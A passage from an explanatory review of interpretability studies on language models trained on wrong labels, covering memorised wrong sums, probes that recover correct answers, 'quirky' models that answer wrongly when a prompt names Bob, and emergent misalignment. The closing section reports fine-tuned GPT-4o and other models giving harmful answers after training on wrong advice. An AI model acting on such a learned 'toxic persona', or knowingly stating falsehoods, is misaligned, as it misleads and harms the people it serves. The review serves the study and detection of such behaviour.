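Overlap alone is weak evidence for that interpretation. The memorisation circuit included a very large number of connections, and if a circuit contains 90% of a network's connections, about 90% of an unrelated circuit will lie inside it by chance. Both circuits also have to read the same digits and write their answers at the same position, so some overlap is likely. Even where they share a connection, the two computations can use it to carry different information.

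### Removing the bridge entity

A stronger test is to remove an intermediate result needed only for the reasoning. To answer a new question about who Adam's mentor has a crush on, the model must first identify the mentor, Drew. It could in principle reproduce a memorised wrong answer directly from the words of the question.

The researchers therefore erased the bridge entity from the hidden states. They trained a linear probe to identify it, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no new probe could exceed 10% accuracy, which usually took at most three rounds. They then put the edited states back into the model and measured the probability of the answer.

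Removing Drew substantially lowered the probability of memorised wrong answers, especially at layer 2. It lowered the probability of correct answers to new questions even more. So memorised answers depend partly on this intermediate result, though they don't strictly need it, and partly on something else.

The controls removed either one random direction or the average of the bridge entities' vectors. A probe for 20 people can use up to 20 directions, so three rounds could remove as many as 60 of the 256 dimensions. Some of the damage to memorised answers may come from removing so much of the hidden state, regardless of what it contained. A fairer control would remove the same number of random directions. This would matter less if most of the effect appeared after the first round, but the paper reports only the final result.

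### Cutting attention heads

The researchers also disabled the most important attention heads by making each token attend only to itself. If the model stored a wrong answer under the exact question, like a dictionary entry, then losing part of the question should make the answer unavailable.

In the two-hop model, one head attended to the starting person, two to the first relation and one to the second relation, matching the steps of the reasoning. The researchers disabled the two first-relation heads together because one could compensate for the loss of the other. Disabling the heads for any one step greatly reduced the model's accuracy on new questions but had less effect on its memorised answers.

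The pattern was different in the addition model, where two heads attended to the thousands digits and two to the hundreds digits. The thousands digits mostly determine the first digit of the sum, and the hundreds digits affect it only through the carry. Disabling the thousands heads badly damaged correct addition and had a smaller effect on memorised answers. Disabling the hundreds heads affected memorised answers by a similar amount but damaged correct addition only mildly.

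This makes sense, because to recall a memorised answer the model has to distinguish one training problem from thousands of others, and the hundreds digit is as useful for that as the thousands digit. The researchers conclude that the model uses many inputs and intermediate results to recall each memorised answer, and can lose any one of them without entirely losing the answer. The finding is consistent with the gradual movement of mislabelled examples through the layers of BERT and OPT.

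It also limits the claim that memorisation relies on reasoning. These cuts damaged the reasoning more than the memory, which suggests that the memorised wrong answer doesn't depend entirely on the correct one.

### A neuron that drops from 2.07 to 0.18

To find out what changes when the addition model memorises, the researchers compared it with a copy saved at step 1,000. They say this copy already solved nearly all the mislabelled problems correctly, although elsewhere the paper says the model reached that level at step 4,000. They then replaced the activations of neurons in the final model's feed-forward layers with the earlier copy's activations on the same problem.

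In the earlier model, the neuron with the most influence on the memorised answer to 3536 + 4028 was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct sum, 7,564, is in the upper range, and the neuron's activation on this problem was 2.07. In the final model, its activation on this problem was 0.18, though its activity on other problems still followed roughly the same ranges, with more irregularities.

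Nikankin and others had found that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules of this kind, each supporting answers in some range. *Reason to Rote* therefore calls the exceptions "outlier heuristics". The model keeps the rule but learns a small local exception that reduces support for 7, so it can output the memorised 6 instead. The exception barely affects neighbouring problems, which would explain why a model can memorise 2,000 wrong sums and still add correctly.

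The neuron was selected for its large influence, so its drop isn't typical of all neurons. The paper shows the same pattern for several other problems, again using the most influential neuron for each. To test the idea more generally, the researchers replaced the activations of a whole feed-forward layer with those from the earlier model. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced memorisation, while accuracy on new problems, which was already nearly perfect in the final model, returned to 100%.

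Activations from before the model memorised the wrong answers still work in the final model, which is the more informative result. If memorisation had reorganised the network, these activations would probably have disrupted its calculations. The final model has mostly kept its encoding of new problems and overrides the result on memorised ones. The test is less specific about how the wrong answers are stored, because replacing a late layer's activations with those of a model that hadn't yet learned the wrong answers would tend to remove the answers however they were stored.

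### A correct rule under 80% wrong labels

In the experiments above, at most 10% of the answers were wrong, and the memorised errors had almost no effect on new problems. The researchers expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the noise rate rises. Liu and Lu found that a network can retain the rule internally even after its answers to new problems have become poor.

Modular addition has a known solution that makes this possible to test. A neuron reads the two numbers through the waves cos(2πωa/113 + φ₁) and cos(2πωb/113 + φ₂). It then supports each possible answer c according to cos(2πωc/113 + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. If the neuron squares the sum of its inputs, the result contains a wave that depends on a + b. Over many neurons with different phases, the unwanted terms cancel and the support for answer c is proportional to

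cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113).

This is largest when c is the correct remainder. Combining neurons with different frequencies ω makes the correct answer stand out more from the others.

Liu and Lu's networks used a different activation function, for which nobody has derived an exact solution, but their weights came close to the same pattern. For each neuron, the researchers found the strongest frequency in its output weights, kept that frequency in both its input and output weights, and deleted everything else. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the filtered network solved new problems almost perfectly. The deleted part alone could still reproduce most of the memorised wrong answers, but it did poorly on new problems.

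Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the correct answer was 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one, because each wrong answer was drawn from 112 possibilities. With binary labels, flipping 80% would teach the model the opposite rule.

The researchers repeated the test on a transformer by keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output head.

| | Correct training answers | Memorised wrong answers | New problems |
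|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

Filtering removed almost two-thirds of the memorised errors and raised accuracy on new problems by 11 points. Removing the effects of wrong labels may not explain the whole gain, because filtering also improved two-layer networks trained only on correct answers. The method works because the researchers knew what the solution looked like. When they instead selected whole neurons by estimated importance, accuracy improved much less. The rule and the memorised answers therefore share neurons, as they do in the addition model of *Reason to Rote*. No one has a comparable formula for the sentiment of a review, so a similar rule in Llama-2 would be much harder to extract.

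### What carries over to pretrained models

*Reason to Rote* avoided pretrained models so that addition skills or wrong facts from pretraining couldn't interfere. Its largest model used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a relative of the Qwen2 model in the noise study, without the pretrained weights. The logit lens again showed the correct digit in earlier layers and the memorised one in later layers. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to four-layer models, but it doesn't show how pretraining would affect it. The paper doesn't report repeating the interventions on this model.

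No published study seems to have repeated those interventions on a pretrained model that was then fine-tuned on wrong labels. The closest evidence from language models is Dankers and Titov's probing result, which resembled overriding on some tasks but varied widely between tasks. A model may not always compute the right answer first, particularly on tasks it hasn't learned well.

Pretrained image models show a similar contrast between layers. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two such models until they reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels in their training data. Leaving out the class a mislabelled image had been given, the nearest class to it in the final hidden states was its true class at most 8% of the time. Memorisation had moved these images away from their true class, and on CIFAR-10 the rate was lower than guessing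 would give.

The researchers then looked at the gradient of each image's loss with respect to the weights in the last four blocks of the network. A layer's weight gradient is the product of the layer's input and the error signal passed back from the output. The error signal is tiny once the image's label is memorised, but rescaling the gradient removes this difference in size, so a cat labelled "dog" still produces a pattern that reflects the features of a cat. Comparing these patterns with the average for each class typically identified the true class of 73% of mislabelled images, ranging from 39% to 93% across datasets and models. Using only the last block lost some of the information about the true class.

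So in these models, earlier blocks keep information about the true class that is no longer obvious in the final hidden states. This is consistent with overriding, but it doesn't show that the model computes the right answer and then rejects it, since representing a cat's features is not the same as computing the answer "cat". The method also detected wrong labels in nine text settings with three language models, and outperformed every other score that needs only the final model.

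More of the information may reach the last layer for images that a network hasn't memorised. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image classifiers from random weights on partly shuffled labels. The classifiers' accuracy on new images peaked early, then fell as they memorised the labels. The accuracy of probes on their hidden states also rose early but usually fell less, even though the researchers had fitted the probes with the same corrupted labels. When they built a linear probe for the last hidden layer and copied it into the network's output weights, accuracy improved immediately in many cases. In those cases, the last hidden layer contained information that the original output weights weren't using.

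Some of the probes' success does not come from training, however, since they scored well above chance even on networks with random weights. When many labels were shuffled, a probe on the early layers of one untrained network scored higher than the network itself did at any point in training.

### Errors without wrong labels

Even without being trained on wrong labels, a pretrained language model can encode the right answer and give a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 2B on three-digit additions, using a set of problems chosen so that half of the model's answers were wrong. Probes on the last layers identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. Even if all their errors were on problems the model got wrong, the probes would still have been right on about 80% of those problems.

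The researchers found that the two input numbers were already easy to read at layer 5, while the sum became readable only in much deeper layers. This is evidence against the possibility that the probes did the addition themselves. The researchers think the probes more likely refine partial and noisy information, which the model's output head fails to use fully, than read a clean copy of the correct answer.

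The rest of the model's output is worth checking before treating such a gap as overriding. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models that had to judge whether answers were correct. The models' output scores were biased towards one verdict, and correcting the threshold on the difference between those scores recovered most of the probes' apparent advantage without looking inside the model. The same check would be useful for the memorised sums, because the correct digit is almost never ranked first at the last layer but could still be ranked second on most problems.

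Late layers can also correct a wrong answer. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes items on which a language model's middle layers favour a wrong answer and its last layers replace it with the right one. A change of answer near the output is therefore not enough to show that a model was trained on wrong labels. An experiment on label noise would have to count such changes on the same items in a model trained on clean labels and in one trained on noisy labels.

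Restoring an overridden answer may also be harder in a large model than in the addition model, which completed the correct sum once it had the correct first digit. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied factual questions that language models answered wrongly even though the right answer could be read from their middle layers. Strengthening the right answer internally fixed the first token in most of these failures in most models, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

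## Models fine-tuned to give systematic wrong answers

A model can fit random wrong labels only by memorising them one at a time, and the amount to memorise grows with the data. If each of 10,000 reviews has a 40% chance of a flipped label, recording which labels are flipped takes about 9,700 bits, because each review needs −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 0.97 bits. A systematic error follows a rule, such as "call a review positive if it contains a positive word". The rule stays the same length however many reviews there are, and a model that learns it will make the same kind of error on new reviews.

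Systematic errors are likely to lower test scores more than random ones, but they are easier to study. A memorised random label mainly affects its own training example, whereas a model that has learned a wrong rule also gives predictably wrong answers on new inputs. Researchers can generate many such inputs and search the model's layers for the correct answer to each one.

### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

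Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to give systematic wrong answers. They built 12 datasets of two-choice questions in which each question has a correct label and a second label that follows a plausible but wrong rule. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Correct label | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Is the review positive? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
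| Inference | Do the two sentences contradict each other? | Does the second contain a word such as "not" or "never"? |
| Hemisphere | Is the city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is the city's longitude above zero? |
| Addition | Is the stated sum right? | Is it the right sum with its first digit raised by one? |

Every prompt contained the name Alice or Bob. The training label was correct if the name was Alice and followed the wrong rule if it was Bob. The researchers fine-tuned eight pretrained models, including Llama-2-7B, separately on each dataset, using rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention and feed-forward layers.

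They then trained linear probes on each layer's hidden states from Alice prompts only, and applied them to Bob prompts. On Alice prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either one. The two often differ on Bob prompts, so the probe's results there show which one it learned.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random item whose answer is "true" above a random one whose answer is "false", so guessing gives 0.5. Early layers gave little signal. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice prompts usually still predicted the correct answer on Bob prompts. In later layers, their predictions sometimes matched the model's wrong output instead.

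Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without looking at Bob prompts. They took the earliest layer whose margin over guessing on Alice prompts was at least 95% of the best layer's. For example, if guessing scored 0.50 and the best layer scored 0.90, they would use the first layer to score at least 0.88.

They summarised the results as the share of a gap that a probe recovers,

(A − A_floor)/(A_ceiling − A_floor),

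where A is the probe's AUROC. The ceiling comes from a final-layer probe trained on correct labels in Alice prompts, and the floor from one trained on wrong labels in Bob prompts. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89, so recovering 89% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.85.

In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. The table compares four of their seven methods. A contrast pair is two copies of a prompt, each followed by a different possible answer.

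| Probe | Alice to Bob | Easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the last prompt token | 81% | 68% |
| Difference between the average "true" and "false" states | 76% | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search, largely without labels | 66% | 54% |

The correct answer was also present in the final layer. A probe trained there on correct labels in Bob prompts scored 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 in Alice prompts. So when an Alice probe fails in a late layer, the information is still there, but either it has changed form or the probe has picked up the output instead.

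It is less clear whether the model uses the directions that the probes found. Mallen and colleagues tested this by reflecting each hidden state h across a plane at right angles to the probe's direction w,

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w,

where μ is the average hidden state and w has length 1. Reflecting along the difference between averages changed the output much more than reflecting along the logistic-regression direction. But the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes carried over best from Alice to Bob. The researchers suggest that the later layers may not cope well with altered states, in which case a small effect doesn't rule out that the model uses the information.

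### How the design favours retention

The Alice prompts have correct labels, so if fine-tuning had destroyed the model's ability to judge reviews, the model would have got many of them wrong and the training loss would have stayed high. One easy solution is for the model to compute the correct answer for every prompt and then, near the output, use the name to determine whether to give that answer. Ordinary noisy data has no such name to indicate which labels are wrong.

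In the five arithmetic datasets, the model has to work out the correct sum even on the Bob prompts, because the wrong answer is that sum with its first digit raised. This is not the main reason for the high recovery, although the Alice prompts could still be. With the best probe, the recovered share averages 85% over the arithmetic datasets and 94% over sentiment, inference and hemispheres, where the wrong rule doesn't depend on the truth. The other datasets are less useful for this comparison, mostly because Alice and Bob behaved too similarly on them.

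The small adapters also improve the probes' recovery, but not by much. With full fine-tuning instead, the best probe's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all the models except the largest. The researchers also note that the new behavior didn't have to compete with large amounts of other knowledge for space in the model. They call for tests in which the prompt doesn't make it obvious which labels are reliable.

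Training on labels randomly flipped at rates below 50% still rewards a model for keeping the correct answer, because that answer remains the best prediction. Keeping it is hardest when every answer in the training set is wrong.

### Training on wrong answers only

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They had another model rate how wrong each answer was, sorted the answers into five levels, and trained each copy on only one level. No single rule produces these answers, so the only pattern to learn is to answer wrongly to about the same degree.

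When the fine-tuned models answered new questions in their own words, their answers were about as wrong as the ones in their training data. But when the researchers offered a correct and a wrong answer as multiple-choice options, the models still gave the correct one a higher probability. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well a truthfulness probe could distinguish answers of that kind from correct ones.

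The multiple-choice result shows that the models hadn't lost the correct answers, but not that the correct answer is active while a model writes a wrong one. Fine-tuning on free-text answers may not have changed how the models handle multiple choice.

A second experiment found that the same false output can come with different internal results. The researchers took 12 facts from recent news and trained models to state a false version of each. One type of training text came from a model instructed to assert the false version. The other described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. The researchers then measured how much truer the probe rated the true statements than the false ones,

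margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements)/s,

where s is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. With the second type of text, most models had a negative margin, meaning that the probe rated the false version as truer. With the first type, the true version more often kept its lead. Whether systematic wrong answers cover up the correct one or replace it therefore depends partly on how the training text presents them.

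A negative margin could also mean that fine-tuning changed the representation in a way that makes the probe inaccurate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) raises this problem for a related method, which looks for words about falsity in a model's hidden states. Models fine-tuned on one false fact scored 0.006 for falsity on that fact, but 0.324 on false facts that only other models had learned. So the method still worked on the fine-tuned models in general, and whatever changed was specific to the fact they had learned. It would help to test the truthfulness probe in the same way, on falsehoods the model was not fine-tuned on.

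### False examples in the prompt

A prompt can also cause systematic errors without any change to the weights. Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts whose worked examples had consistently swapped labels, and found that middle layers often gave better answers than the full model. With 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correctly labeled ones, compared with 15 points lower for random labels. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the label that the swap implied about twice as often as it did without examples, so its errors followed the pattern in the prompt.

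In almost every dataset, accuracy with correct examples and accuracy with false examples diverged at nearly the same depth, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B. The late attention heads were mostly responsible for the divergence. Zeroing all of GPT-J's heads after layer 16 raised its accuracy on falsely labelled prompts by 10 points, about as much as removing the late layers. Zeroing the late feed-forward parts raised it by less than one point.

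Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input, and identified five in GPT-J using a toy dataset. These heads copy false labels from the prompt into the answer. Removing them closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts, averaged over 14 other datasets, and hardly affected accuracy with correct examples.

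A quirky model can't make its errors by copying false labels, because its test prompt contains none. The wrong rule has to be in its weights, and attention can supply only the name "Bob" and the words of the question. But in both kinds of model, the correct answer is easier to read in the middle layers than near the output. Zeroing a quirky model's late attention heads on Bob prompts would show whether attention is as important in that model.

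The middle layers' correct answers also depend on what the label words mean. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers no longer did better than guessing. The model had evidently been relying on an association it learned in pretraining between good reviews and the word "positive", and the false examples then overrode that association. Training on flipped sentiment labels uses the same words, so it might override the same association.

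### When a probe and an output disagree

A probe can be more accurate than a model's output even when the model does not clearly represent the right answer internally. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 in its output, and the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.55. The probe counts as correct, although it barely favours the right answer.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked how often this happens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by sorting disagreements between the probe and the output by how confident each was. In some cases where the output was confidently wrong, the probe was uncertain, but in others it was confidently right, which is the pattern one would expect from an overridden answer. The probe and the output also did well on different questions.

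The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on the three datasets. The combined score comes from a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities.

| Dataset | Output | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, science questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the model's output rarely contradicted each other confidently, and in most disagreements at least one of them was uncertain. The probe did better largely because it was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right. On CREAK, the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong in a significant number of cases, but the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's output was no better than guessing on CREAK, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt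 would probably have changed the pattern.

This objection is weaker for quirky models, since Liu and colleagues studied pretrained models that nobody had trained to make errors. They also focused on the final layer, whereas the quirky models' probes transferred best in the middle layers. But AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the items, so a recovery of 89% doesn't show how confident the probes were. Counting the Bob prompts on which the probe and the output confidently disagree would address the objection directly.

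Sun and colleagues had a similar concern, that their arithmetic probes were only refining partial information. In the quirky addition task, at least, the probe is unlikely to have done the whole calculation, because the false sums can be too high or too low, and no linear function of a, b and c can separate correct sums from errors in both directions. The layer must already contain some information about whether the sum is right, though that information could still be partial.

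Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, partly answer the argument from uncertainty. They sampled 30 answers to each question and let a probe choose among them. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. The large gains included trivia questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer only occasionally, so the model wasn't just guessing among many answers.

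However, the probe read each answer after the model had written it, and recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. Also, when Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, it rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output probabilities, unless the two tasks needed similar skills. A probe's success at finding correct answers to trivia questions is therefore little evidence that it would work on sentiment tasks.

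### Fine-tuning as a thin layer over older abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing abilities in place. They propose that if the pretrained model computes f(x), the fine-tuned model often computes g(f(x)), where g is a small added transformation called a wrapper. If they are right, we should expect a model fine-tuned on wrong labels to still compute the correct answers internally.

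In the main experiment, researchers trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one, without learning to count b. A model that did this should still contain its original ability to count a.

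Evidence suggests that the fine-tuned model kept its ability to count a's. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its accuracy at counting a's, while its accuracy on the new task fell. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the model's layers. When retrained to count a's, the model reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

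The researchers found something similar in models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one condition, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps, compared with a rise from 12% to 31% in a model pretrained without twists.

Fine-tuning does not always leave the old ability intact. At the higher of the two fine-tuning learning rates, a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, probes predicted the count of "a" less accurately when the old ability was only loosely related to the new task. Fast relearning is also only indirect evidence that an ability survived, since a partly damaged ability might recover quickly too.

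A consistent flip would be an especially simple wrapper, because g only has to reverse the answer, although Jain and colleagues didn't train on wrong labels. Bob's arithmetic rule has this form too. Random flips don't have it, because no function of the correct answer can predict which labels are wrong. Their closest equivalent is a model that keeps its general rule and adds many small exceptions, as the addition model with memorised wrong sums did.

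### Internal features that change before the score

Earlier work had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They also varied the share of incorrect answers and measured what changed inside the model.

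"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's middle-layer hidden states into features and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's hidden states produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' hidden states reduced such answers.

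The researchers then trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were incorrect. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers to 44 unrelated prompts that promote harm or illegal or unethical acts. It rose above zero when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the score was still 0%.

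But the score doesn't measure accuracy on the training task, so at 5% the models might already have been giving worse health advice. A feature's activity can also rise slightly without changing any answer, whereas the score counts only answers that cross a threshold. We would therefore expect the feature's activity to rise before the score even if both changes had the same cause. The experiment shows that a model can change internally without a change in its score, but it doesn't show that features always give early warning of a drop in accuracy.

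Two later studies support the idea that such training amplifies something already in the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They also found that fine-tuning suppressed features related to safety and the assistant's identity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before fine-tuning and compares them with random ones, which makes it less likely that fine-tuning created them.

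It is still unclear which wrong answers have the largest effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the mathematics answers used for training became more wrong. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because their scoring excludes absurd or satirical answers, which were more common after training on obviously wrong advice.

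The misalignment was easy to reverse. The misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps on correct code, and to 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. By the end of retraining, however, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on correct code.
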